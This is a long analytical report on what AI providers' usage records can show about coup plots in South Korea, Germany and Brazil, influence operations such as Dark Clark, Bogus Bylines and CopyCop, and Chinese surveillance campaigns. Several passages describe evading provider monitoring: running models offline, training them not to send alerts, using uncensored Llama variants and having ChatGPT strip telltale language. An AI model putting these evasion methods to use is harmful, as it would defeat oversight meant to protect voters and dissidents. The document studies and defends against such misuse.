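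Investigators say that Lee Kwang-woo, the head bodyguard in the Presidential Security Service, asked ChatGPT about "martial law", "declaration of martial law" and "dissolution of the National Assembly" at 8:30 that evening, about two hours before the president declared martial law. Gizmodo's *Investigators Say South Korean President's Bodyguard Asked ChatGPT About 'Martial Law'* took this account from the Korean newspaper Hankyoreh. Lee's lawyer did not deny that Lee asked the questions, but said that the forensic examination got the time wrong and that Lee asked them after the declaration.

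If the lawyer is right that the query came after the president declared martial law, it is very weak evidence, since anyone in South Korea might have looked up martial law by then. Far fewer people had a reason to do so at 8:30, before the declaration. Gizmodo concludes that a query that early would mean Lee knew of the plan, which is plausible but slightly too strong. He could have heard a rumour, and looking something up doesn't show that he agreed to help.

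Investigators found the queries while examining digital records in a case against Lee, who faced charges of obstructing Yoon's arrest and questions about deleted data. His lawyer's complaint about forensics suggests that they recovered the queries from a device rather than getting them from OpenAI. Gizmodo does not mention OpenAI giving a warning or being asked for records, so the case is not evidence that a provider's monitoring can detect a coup. Police can recover such traces without the company's help. *Conversational AI forensics* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for collecting them from ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude. A local model that saved its chats might also have left Lee's questions on his machine.

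OpenAI's log, if the company still had it, could have helped settle the disputed time. With a local model, investigators would have only the clock on the user's machine, which the user can change.

OpenAI probably could not have raised the alarm that evening. Under the rules it applied several months later in the Tumbler Ridge case, it would call the police only if it saw signs of credible and imminent planning, and Lee's questions contained no plan. A reviewer would also have had to know that this user guarded the president, and would have had only two hours to act.

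### How long had the preparations lasted?

Earlier preparations might have given more warning. In December 2025, a special counsel concluded that Yoon had been preparing martial law for about 14 months, since before October 2023. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Former President Yoon began preparations for martial law in 2023* (2025) describes the evidence. At a dinner with party leaders in November 2022, Yoon said, "I have emergency presidential authority. I'll wipe everything out." A former senior security official testified to hearing in July or August 2022 that Yoon planned to impose martial law after the 2024 general election. Generals who later played central roles moved into important posts in a reshuffle, and their appointments matched entries in a notebook belonging to Noh Sang-won, a former military intelligence commander. *South Korean ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol began preparations for martial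 law* (Yoon, 2025) reported that the special counsel's team had indicted 27 people.

The trial court did not accept this timeline. In February 2026, it sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection, but found that he had decided to use force against the Assembly only around 1 December 2024, two days before he acted. The presiding judge thought the preparations too careless for a long-term plan, according to The Korea Herald's *'Long-term plan for dictatorship unlikely'*. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *윤석열 계엄모의 시기 내란 이틀 전으로 판단* reported that the court said Yoon might only have been venting frustration when he talked of emergency powers.

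The court discounted the notebook mainly because nobody could show when Noh had written it. Segye Ilbo's *부정된 '노상원 수첩'…"장기독재 위해 준비된 계엄" 논리 깨져* gives the court's other reasons. The notebook listed two generals who took up new commands in October 2023 but not two others who did the same. Police had also found it on a desk at Noh's mother's home, and the court thought he was unlikely to have left the key document of a year-long conspiracy there.

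The original team of prosecutors has appealed against the two-day finding and still argues that planning began before October 2023, according to Financial News' *Special Prosecutor Team Says DCC Has Been Preparing for Martial Law* (2026). The article also reports that a second team sees signs of preparation at the Defense Counterintelligence Command from the first half of 2024. In a separate case, an appeals court sentenced Yoon to 23 years in December 2026 over drones that he allegedly sent to North Korea to create a pretext for martial law, according to 이 (2026), in *[일지]12·3 비상계엄 선포부터 尹 '일반이적' 2심 선고까지*. Prosecutors date the drone operation to October 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a plot that began in December. The appeals court in the insurrection case will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

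AI records could have given 14 months of warning or two days, depending on which account is right, or none if the plotters did not use AI. The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, did several jobs that a chatbot could easily help with. According to the Korea Times (2025), he gave Yoon a report on the available troops and police, and drafts of the declaration, the public address and the emergency decrees. Yoon had him remove a night-time curfew and approved the final version the next day. The decree banned all political activity, including meetings of lawmakers. If Kim had drafted it on a hosted service, the provider would have held far stronger evidence than Lee's three queries.

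That evidence would probably have been most useful in court, because the log, unlike the notebook, would have shown when he wrote each draft. Private notes can also be more cryptic than messages to a chatbot, because someone who wants a useful answer usually has to explain more. On 5 November 2024, the counterintelligence commander wrote a phone note that used single letters for people's names, and two teams of prosecutors have taken the same letter to mean different men, according to Financial News (2026).

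A record of who knew what can also protect people. In November 2026, South Korea's Supreme Court overturned former prime minister Han Duck-soo's conviction for aiding the martial law bid. The justices held, by nine votes to three, that prosecutors had proved neither that he meant to help nor that he knew of the plan beforehand, WFTV's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports. Dated messages might have shown whether he knew.

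People talked before the coup, but their warnings did not stop it. The security official's account became important evidence only afterwards. Opposition politicians said publicly in August 2024 that the government was preparing martial law, and the president's office dismissed this. The coup failed because people resisted it on the night, and the judge who first sentenced Han credited the courage of those who protected the Assembly. This supports the argument that AI could remove an important human check, although the check in this case was resistance more than early warning.

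### How plots came to light in Germany and Brazil

German police found the plotters before they acted. In December 2022, about 3,000 officers raided a network of Reichsbürger ("citizens of the Reich"), who deny that the modern German state is legitimate. Prosecutors accused the network of planning to storm the parliament in Berlin and install a government led by Heinrich XIII Prinz Reuss, a minor aristocrat. The network included a former member of parliament and former soldiers. Investigators had come across it that spring while looking into a plot by other extremists to kidnap the health minister, and had then watched the suspects and tapped their phones. The network was trying to recruit soldiers and police officers, and each new approach risked exposing it.

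Brazil's investigators learned most of what they know about Jair Bolsonaro's attempted coup after it had failed. Bolsonaro lost the presidential election in October 2022 but still controlled the government. The commanders of the army and air force later testified that he had shown them plans to overturn the result and that they had refused to take part. Neither raised a public alarm at the time. In January 2023, after Bolsonaro had left office, police found a draft decree at the home of his former justice minister. They later recovered deleted files from the devices of Bolsonaro's aide, Mauro Cid, who agreed to cooperate. Investigators also found a plan to kill the president-elect, which a general had printed in the presidential palace. The Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro in September 2025.

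Neither investigation began with an AI company's records, but this is weak evidence about what such records could do, because ChatGPT became available only on 30 November 2022, a week before the German raids. In both cases, the plotters' position affected what investigators could find in advance. German police could follow a group outside the government for months, while Brazil's federal police gathered their main evidence after the suspect had left office.

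Any such comparison leaves out plots that nobody discovered, so the known cases cannot show how often surveillance fails or whether quieter plotters avoid written records altogether.

### A calculation of false alarms

It would be hard for a provider to find plotters by scanning everybody's conversations, because plotters are so rare. Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, or between three and four a year worldwide.

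Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and 100 of them are plotting a coup. A classifier catches 90 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the other users. It produces 90 true alarms and about 120,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 1,300 is real. If each alarm took ten minutes to review, reviewing them all would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. To reduce the false alarms to 90, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about one innocent user in 13 million.

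The wrongly flagged people would include novelists, law students, journalists and officers who study past coups for their work. Under a repressive government, a list of 120,000 supposed plotters would endanger the people on it.

Investigators do much better if they already know which group to search. Suppose a witness tells them that a military command is involved. It has 2,000 staff with accounts on the service, and 20 of them belong to the plot. At the same error rates, the classifier would find 18 of the 20 and probably flag no innocent person. But it would raise more false alarms in this group, because military staff have lawful reasons to ask about troop movements and emergency powers. The last row of the table therefore uses a false-alarm rate a hundred times higher.

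| Accounts searched | Plotters among them | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.2 billion | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 90 | About 120,000 | 0.07 percent |
| 2,000 at one command | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 18 | About 0.2 | 99 percent |
| 2,000 at one command | 20 | 1 in 100 | 18 | About 20 | 48 percent |

Even with the higher error rate, nearly half the alarms are real, and investigators can check 38 people by hand. The improvement comes from the witness rather than a better classifier. The witness narrows the search from all users, among whom one person in 12 million is a plotter, to the command, where one in 100 is. Records used this way help investigators who already have a lead, as long as they can get a warrant before the provider deletes the text.

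Reviewing many sessions, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, would also reduce false alarms. A student might ask about martial law for an essay, but few students would spend three months comparing the loyalty of army units. The method works best against plotters who rely heavily on a hosted model, and would do little against someone who asks only a few questions shortly before a coup.

### Who would receive the warning?

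Even if OpenAI had understood Lee's questions at 8:30, a warning through normal channels, such as a call to the police, could have tipped off the plotters. The head of the national police later received a 12-year sentence for his part in the insurrection, and the head of the Seoul police received ten years, according to Just Security. The same court sentenced the defence minister to 30 years and the head of the Assembly's own security guard to three.

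The intelligence service would have been an uncertain choice too. Its former deputy director, Hong Jang-won, revealed that Yoon had ordered him that night to help the counterintelligence command round people up. Herald Business' *Special prosecutor moves to indict ex-NIS deputy chief Hong Jang-won* reports that prosecutors later suspected him of helping to justify martial law to the American CIA, which he denies. If prosecutors and Hong still disagree about his role long after the event, a foreign company could hardly have judged his loyalty within two hours.

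It would have been better to warn the National Assembly. Its members had the power to repeal martial law, and two hours' notice might have let them gather before the soldiers arrived. But a company would have to be very sure of its evidence before telling a parliament that the president was about to seize power. If the bodyguard had only been curious, the warning could cause a political crisis for no reason. Opposition politicians would have reason to exaggerate weak evidence, and the government could dismiss even a well-founded warning as foreign interference.

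Davidson and colleagues want companies to tell trusted outsiders who is using their AI systems in sensitive settings, such as the military, and for what. The recipients would include expert bodies and legislators from all major parties, as well as officials in the executive. They also propose that AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Having several recipients would make it harder for one compromised official to suppress a warning, although every extra recipient would also see the false alarms. Someone running a model on their own hardware could avoid the alerts by keeping the machine offline or training the model not to send them.

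When the police are outside the plot, as they were in Germany, a provider can report to them. When the government itself is the suspect, records may have to survive until someone independent can request them. South Korea's Supreme Court found that Yoon had falsified the official martial law proclamation and later destroyed it. Police also suspect his former chief of staff of ordering staff to wipe some 1,000 computers at the presidential office, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-presidential chief of staff under police questioning in martial law probe* (2026). If that is true, chats with a model that ran on those computers could have been erased too, but the chief of staff could not have had an AI company's copy wiped in the same way.

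## What do usage records reveal about election interference?

An influence operation has to publish something, so journalists and researchers can study part of it without an AI company's help. The company's records may also show earlier stages, such as drafts, instructions and reports to whoever pays for the work.

Of the three operations compared here, OpenAI investigated two through the operators' ChatGPT accounts. Researchers had to study the third, CopyCop, from outside because its operators apparently ran open-weight models on their own servers. All three tried to mislead the public, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of interference, such as falsifying a vote count. Much of the material in the first two concerned the wars in Ukraine and Iran rather than a particular vote.

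### Progress reports written in ChatGPT

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which covers a Russian operation it named Dark Clark and an Iranian one it named Bogus Bylines. Dark Clark targeted Latin America, where much of its activity aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation and some aimed to influence politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create the campaign material.

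Some of these reports concerned the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on India's relations with Latin America. Its apparent head, Mia Clark, did not exist. Lautman writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research by local staff. A reader of its website would have seen a small think tank doing ordinary work, and a search for machine-written propaganda would probably have found little.

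The internal reports covered salaries, hiring and firing. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, OpenAI concluded from this that the operators probably controlled the centre and did not merely work for it. The staff apparently did not know they were working for a Russian group. OpenAI called the operation the most complex attempt to run a front identity that it had disrupted in two and a half years.

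Other reports described hoaxes. The operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet did report such an event. After a Polish news story about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

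In Ecuador, the operators claimed to have used a forged email address to get schools to swear loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and Erik Prince, the former head of the military contractor Blackwater. According to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, OpenAI found local news stories that matched this claim, as well as a denial from the education ministry. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group spread a fake recording of a water company employee warning that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water supply to La Paz. The government denied it.

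The operators' reports linked the false recording, the school events in Peru and the think tank's articles to one group. Without those reports, the three would have looked unrelated to most observers, although Bolivians did not need OpenAI to learn that the recording was false.

#### Why investigators could not take the reports at face value

The operators had a reason to exaggerate because they were writing for a superior. They asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, even if they had no part in them, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. OpenAI therefore checked their claims against news coverage, fact checks and official statements, and could not corroborate all of them.

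False claims of credit also make it harder to identify the client. The operators claimed responsibility for a made-up story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Investigators had previously linked that story to Politology, a network that grew out of the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. The operators also asked ChatGPT about Politology much more often than about any other Russian organisation. They may have belonged to it, but a group that wanted to copy a rival or take credit for its work might behave the same way. OpenAI could not settle the question and did not name a Russian state agency.

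Lautman also mentions that in July 2026 the research group INPACT found invoices showing that the Politology network had paid for ChatGPT and Claude. The invoices were tied to a man who coordinated the network's activities in the Central African Republic. An invoice can identify a customer more directly than a prompt can, but INPACT did not establish whether these accounts were connected to Dark Clark.

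### Seven journalists who did not exist

In Bogus Bylines, ChatGPT contributed more to what readers eventually saw. The operators wrote to it in Persian and had it edit an English draft to suit a particular publication's requirements. It then wrote an email offering the article to the editor. Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media* reports that after an article appeared, the operators also asked ChatGPT for comments to post as if they were ordinary readers.

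They placed almost 100 articles under seven false names in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Most were about the conflict between the United States and Iran. The Middle East Monitor, a London-based site, published at least 21 articles by four of the supposed journalists, according to NBC News. Another persona posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where staff do not review posts before publication.

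An editor could have found some of the clues without OpenAI. One persona, Ervin B. Hoskins, claimed to be an American freelance writer, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that Instagram's public account information placed him in Iran and X showed a connection through a "West Asia" version of its app. Those clues would have exposed only one of the seven writers. OpenAI could see the Persian instructions behind the English articles and the accompanying pitches and comments.

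OpenAI still could not tell from the records who the client was. It said the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm running a campaign for hire, but it could not identify the firm or show that the Iranian government had directed it. The first article OpenAI found dates from July 2025, fifteen months before it announced the bans.

### How the Breakout Scale measures reach

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads from the place where its operators first post it. Ben Nimmo devised the scale in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and later worked on OpenAI's investigations.

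| Category | How far the campaign spreads | OpenAI's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It stays in one community on one platform | |
| 2 | It appears on several platforms without spreading, or spreads among communities on one platform | Bogus Bylines' social media comments |
| 3 | It spreads among several communities on several platforms | |
| 4 | Mainstream media pick it up | Bogus Bylines' articles |
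| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | Dark Clark |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | |

The ratings in Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* put two parts of the same Iranian operation, its comments and its articles, two categories apart. The comments typically drew likes, views and replies in single or double digits, many from the operators' own accounts, while the articles drew on the audiences of real publications. In their internal reports, the operators used a misleading calculation that made the comments look more successful.

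Dark Clark was the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI said it had disrupted. That rating can depend on a few remarks by public figures, even if the operation had a small audience before they spoke, and it does not measure whether anyone changed their mind or vote. The operation would have reached Category 6 if Poland had introduced an entry ban because of the hoax, but a politician only suggested one.

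### What smaller cases add

In June 2026, OpenAI reported on two operations it linked to China. One opposed building data centres in the United States and also targeted Chinese people overseas. Its operators wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and posed online as Chinese immigrants in America, including students, mothers and investors. OpenAI says its models refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese political commentator named Li. A refused request produces nothing to publish, so only the provider can see whom the operators tried to attack.

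The other operation criticised American tariffs. One of its accounts on X had also posted images that an earlier Chinese operation had used against the president of the Philippines. OpenAI considered this too little to prove a connection. Even an investigator who can read the prompts may need public material to link two operations, and that material may not be enough.

Requests can be especially good evidence of deception. In August 2026, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, supposedly a community of experts in Israel. *OpenAI shuts down Russia-linked ChatGPT accounts over ‘covert influence campaign’* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reports that the operators told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues that they might be Russian speakers. If ChatGPT did this well, the published posts would lack those clues, but OpenAI would still have the instruction.

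OpenAI began that inquiry with AI-written social media posts and followed them to the institute's website. It examined 36 articles there attributed to supposed experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere. Outsiders could have checked this too. The institute listed as affiliates at least three current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and none of the three had heard of the institute.

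Developers sometimes uncover election interference with help from outside researchers. In August 2024, OpenAI banned accounts that an Iranian operation had used to write about both sides in the American presidential election for five websites posing as news outlets. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024), the investigation benefited from information that Microsoft had published a week earlier. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 2 on a six-category scale of impact.

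### CopyCop from the outside

CopyCop is a Russian network of websites that imitate news outlets, political parties and fact-checkers. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the cybersecurity company Recorded Future attributed at least 200 new sites to the network, in addition to 94 that had targeted Germany's February 2025 election. Recorded Future thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the network with support from the Moscow-based Center for Geopolitical Expertise and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

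Most of the articles are real news stories rewritten by a language model. They keep a site looking like a working newspaper until the operators need it for a fabricated story. When Recorded Future examined one batch of 35 American-themed sites, only six had carried CopyCop's own stories or attracted mentions on social media.

#### The evidence for local models

The operators sometimes forgot to delete a model's remarks. An article from February 2025 included a model's note that it would rewrite the text and format it as JSON, a data format that other software can read. The note also gave the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data supposedly ended, as January 2023. This is good evidence that a language model rewrote the article, and the JSON suggests that a program handled the results, but a hosted model could have left the same remark.

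Recorded Future relied largely on Dougan's own statements to work out where the model ran. At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news. He mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama and admitted that he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to use in fine-tuning. In a French television interview that June, he claimed to run his own models instead of using commercial APIs. The footage showed a script calling Ollama, which runs models locally.

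Recorded Future also found that a site tied to Dougan had a login page for Open WebUI, software for chatting with a model through a web browser. The Washington Post and the US Treasury had already reported that the GRU was paying for his AI servers.

CopyCop probably used models on servers its operators controlled, because Dougan's statements, the script and the Treasury's account agree. Some of this evidence would be weak on its own. Dougan may exaggerate, and he has taunted researchers and journalists with parody websites. Open WebUI can connect to hosted models as well as local ones.

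The evidence that CopyCop used particular models is weaker. Recorded Future looked for a Llama model with a similar knowledge cutoff and found one with a cutoff of March 2023, two months later than the date in the article. Models' statements about their own cutoffs are often wrong. Recorded Future then named the two most popular uncensored versions on public registries, dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b and Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored. CopyCop could just as easily have used a less popular version, or one that Dougan had fine-tuned himself. Recorded Future says in its key findings that CopyCop is likely using both models, but in its detailed discussion it says only that CopyCop is potentially using one of them.

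Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and Recorded Future thinks this contributed to the operators' mistakes. Another leftover passage contained a request for clarification about what the JSON should contain. Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024. Operators who switched to a better model or proofread their articles would leave fewer such remarks for researchers to find.

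#### How researchers linked the websites

The 35 American-themed sites were all registered on 29 January 2025. Most used Cloudflare, a service that can hide the server behind a website, but Recorded Future traced them with near certainty to a single address at the cloud company Akamai. The same address hosted pages for a fictional fact-checking organisation called Truefact. Another Truefact page was on a Russian server that almost certainly also hosted Dougan's personal projects and an older CopyCop site. Two other Truefact pages were initially copies of sites that CopyCop had used during France's 2024 election.

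The researchers used these connections to trace an unfamiliar American news site to a known operator. They also found at least 43 disposable email addresses used to register groups of French sites. Neither finding required information about the AI model.

Investigators can link a website to its operators through shared servers and still not know what the site is for. Recorded Future linked the site of a fictitious French royalist party to CopyCop, but found no other mention of the address online and could not tell why the operators kept it. If they had asked a hosted model to write the party's manifesto, the prompt might have shown why.

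### What each view could show

| Question | OpenAI's records of Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines | Outside evidence on CopyCop |
|---|---|---|
| When did the work happen? | Dates of prompts and drafts | Dates of website registrations and publications |
| What did the operators want? | Their instructions and internal reports | Inference from the stories, plus Dougan's statements |
| Who was the client? | Unidentified in both cases | The GRU, according to the Washington Post and the US Treasury |
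| Who did the work? | Salaries, hiring and firing at Dark Clark's think tank | A named operator and a Moscow organisation, but no staff list |
| How far did it spread? | Operators' claims, which OpenAI checked against public material | Public sharing and engagement |

Outsiders knew more about CopyCop's client than OpenAI knew about either of the other two, but they relied on more than the websites. Dougan spoke in public, and a newspaper and a government investigated his backers. A more discreet operator might have remained anonymous. In a Chinese operation, the best clue to an organisation's involvement was also public. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) notes that some of the Latin American news sites that carried the operation's articles connected the named author with a Chinese company.

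Outside researchers also gave timely warnings about elections. On 17 September 2025, eleven days before Moldova's parliamentary election, Recorded Future published a description of CopyCop's attacks on the country's president. It also warned about activity ahead of Armenia's 2026 election. In April 2025, CopyCop had probably produced a deepfake (a realistic fake video) in which a girl falsely accused Armenia's prime minister of sexual abuse. An impostor website for the country's Green Party followed in June. Because the warning came before Armenia's election, it could not show whether any of this affected the vote.

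Researchers can spot a website before it publishes anything false. CopyCop's operators registered Truefact's address in March 2025 but did not start hosting its sites there until July. A researcher who notices such a registration may have months to prepare, even if the operators write every article on a private machine.

Investigators would have lost much more evidence if Dark Clark had switched to a local model. The forged emails, fake recordings and news stories would still have existed, but OpenAI would not have had the reports that connected them or discussed the think tank's staff. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators were using AI as a shortcut and that "in this case it helped get them caught". They could have taken almost the same shortcut with an open-weight model, because writing an internal report does not require the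 most capable system.

### Do these operations have much effect?

Losing sight of influence operations may matter even though many of those that AI companies expose have hardly any audience. OpenAI's first report on the subject, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), found that the company's services had not significantly increased the audiences of the campaigns it described. Nimmo said at the time that AI helps people produce and translate material but does not solve the problem of distributing it credibly, according to Michigan Public (2024). He also warned against complacency, since an operation that has failed for years may suddenly reach a large audience.

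Dark Clark shows that his warning was reasonable. Its operators reached politicians through schools, local researchers and established news outlets. AI generated only a minority of their work, so the case is poor evidence that AI makes propaganda more effective. It is better evidence that a provider's records can expose an operation with real reach, even when the operators work mostly by other means.

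Bogus Bylines supports a stronger claim about AI itself. Linvill thinks AI helped the Iranian operators write English that legitimate outlets would publish, which would have been much harder for them a few years earlier. Even so, neither case shows that an operation changed the result of an election. The Polish politician might well have called for a similar ban without the hoax. OpenAI exposed the operation about five months after the emails to Peruvian schools, too late to stop that attempt, but its findings could help authorities and editors recognise the group's next one.

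Like the known coup plots, OpenAI's cases include only what someone discovered. A campaign run entirely on private machines would not appear among them, even if it reached many voters.

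## What do usage records reveal about surveillance and repression?

Unlike an influence operation, a security service can watch and threaten people without publishing anything. Outsiders therefore have less to study, and could learn more from a developer's records. But in two Chinese cases that OpenAI has described at length, it held only a small part of the usage records. The users brought paperwork and faulty code to ChatGPT, and apparently did the main work with other models.

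### A tool for watching protests abroad

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a cluster of accounts that the company banned and disclosed in February 2025. The users wrote in Chinese, were active during mainland Chinese business hours and seemed to type their requests by hand. They asked for background on politicians in Australia, Cambodia and the United States. They also had ChatGPT translate screenshots, some of them showing announcements of protests in Western cities for the rights of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, China.

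Some of the users wrote sales pitches for a product they called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to the pitches, it collected posts from X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, searched them for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and passed the results to the Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that the results had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. OpenAI could not verify the descriptions, and people selling such a tool have a reason to invent important customers.

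Another account in the cluster asked ChatGPT to fix code that seemed to belong to the same tool. The model that appeared most often in the code was llama3.1:8b, a version of Meta's open-weight Llama small enough for many laptops, which the code ran through Ollama. OpenAI found no sign that the tool ran on OpenAI models and could not see whether anyone had used the code.

OpenAI therefore had the sales pitch, part of the code and the name of a model, but not the posts the tool collected or the names of the people it picked out. A company hosting the model could have seen every post the tool submitted for analysis and worked out from them which protesters the users were watching. OpenAI said that a proper assessment would need information from others, including whoever operates the open-source models. If a model runs locally, its operator may be the group under investigation.

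OpenAI forbids the use of its models for communications surveillance, including by governments, so it had grounds to ban the accounts. But OpenAI could not shut down a tool that ran on Llama by banning them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes similar requests that came later. One user wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client, that would scan platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. This user did not do any monitoring with ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify that a Chinese government body had ever used the probe. A second user, probably connected to a government body, wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". Proposals can be very early evidence because people write them before the system exists, but many never win a contract.

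### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. She had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The user already had an outline in six parts:

- post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi
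- attack her stance on immigration, partly by emailing Japanese politicians in the name of foreign residents
- use fake accounts and real internet users to complain about the cost of living
- accuse her of far-right leanings
- stir up anger about American tariffs
- spread favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped for a while. At the end of October, the user came back with a status report on the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it. The report covered the first five parts and left out Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operation had approached Japanese influencers for support and launched several hashtags, including one that meant "right-wing symbiont".

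OpenAI searched for that hashtag and found a small number of posts using it on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site. The posts began in late October and carried memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and about tariffs. In November, accounts posted the same memes under a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag. One YouTube channel used both versions for essentially the same video, so the operators had probably corrected their own Japanese.

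Hardly anyone saw this material. The YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI probably found only part of the campaign, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days.

Nobody has established which AI models, if any, the campaign used. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and OpenAI thinks they did not come from its models. The Week's *China could be co-opting ChatGPT to suppress dissidents* quotes Axios as saying the campaign likely used locally hosted Chinese models. That is a reasonable guess because the same user wrote elsewhere about trying such models, but OpenAI concluded only that the campaign seemed to have gone ahead without ChatGPT.

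### What the user claimed and what OpenAI could check

A ChatGPT user regularly asked it to edit reports on "cyber special operations", a term for covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. OpenAI counted more than 100 tactics that the reports mentioned.

The figures in these reports are the user's own. One report claimed that 300 operators worked on such campaigns in the user's province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. According to another, the user's unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3 percent) had received more than 300 shares or comments. A monthly report said that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, which are open-weight language models, and with YOLOv8, which detects objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm these trials.

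Officials may exaggerate when they write to superiors, as the Dark Clark operators did. The engagement figure is more believable than the staffing figure, because a unit trying to impress someone probably wouldn't invent such a poor result, unless it thought 150 successful posts was a good one.

OpenAI could compare some of the other claims with public material.

| What the user described | What OpenAI found in public | What it could not confirm |
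|---|---|---|
| Hashtags against Takaichi | One of the named hashtags, with memes on matching themes | That anyone approached Japanese influencers |
| A website exposing personal details of more than 20 dissidents | A site bearing the name the user gave, which OpenAI had linked to a Chinese operation in 2024 | How much pressure it put on them |
| A fake obituary and gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian | An X account that posted an obituary in August 2023, and a news report about the rumour | Who ran the X account |
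| Thousands of complaints meant to get the dissident Hui Bo restricted on X | A restriction on his account, and impostor accounts in the search results | That anyone sent the complaints, or that they caused the restriction |
| Operators posing as American immigration officials to warn a dissident | No match | The whole account |
| A forged American court document, sent to a platform to get an account removed | No match | The whole account |

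The Takaichi hashtag is the strongest of these matches because the phrase was rare and slightly unnatural Japanese, and an unrelated person would be unlikely to choose it in the same fortnight. The obituary is weaker evidence of inside knowledge because Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on the false rumour in October 2023, so the user could have read about it. Hui Bo's restriction is weaker still, since X might have imposed it for another reason.

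### What OpenAI learned from the paperwork

Lyngaas reported for CNN, in *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official's use of ChatGPT*, that the official had used the chatbot like a diary. Each kind of entry gave OpenAI information that it could not get from the public posts.

The draft plan named the target and set out the lines of attack about two weeks before the hashtag appeared. A researcher watching social media could not have known about the campaign at that stage. The plan could have been an early warning, but OpenAI published the case only in February 2026, four months after the request.

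OpenAI then knew from the status report what to search for. Without the hashtag, few researchers would have noticed a cartoon with 108 views, let alone connected it with Chinese police. However, one X account that used the hashtag in November had spent several days in January insulting Li Ying, a dissident better known as Teacher Li, and the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders. Chinese security forces had already targeted both, so a patient outside researcher who found that account might have suspected who was behind it.

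The other reports connected incidents that had looked separate, such as the obituary, the website and the impostor accounts. Chinese police had already been linked to this kind of work in 2023, when Meta attributed a long-running operation called Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement and the US Department of Justice accused Chinese officers of harassing dissidents online. OpenAI added much more detail about how the work was organised.

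Some of the most revealing passages were about events offline. The user described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman in China whom officers suspected of writing a pro-Taiwan tweet. In another case, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed the posters and circulated the pictures as though they were authentic. Someone who saw such a picture online would think the neighbours were angry. The police's role appeared only in the internal report, and OpenAI had no way to verify it.

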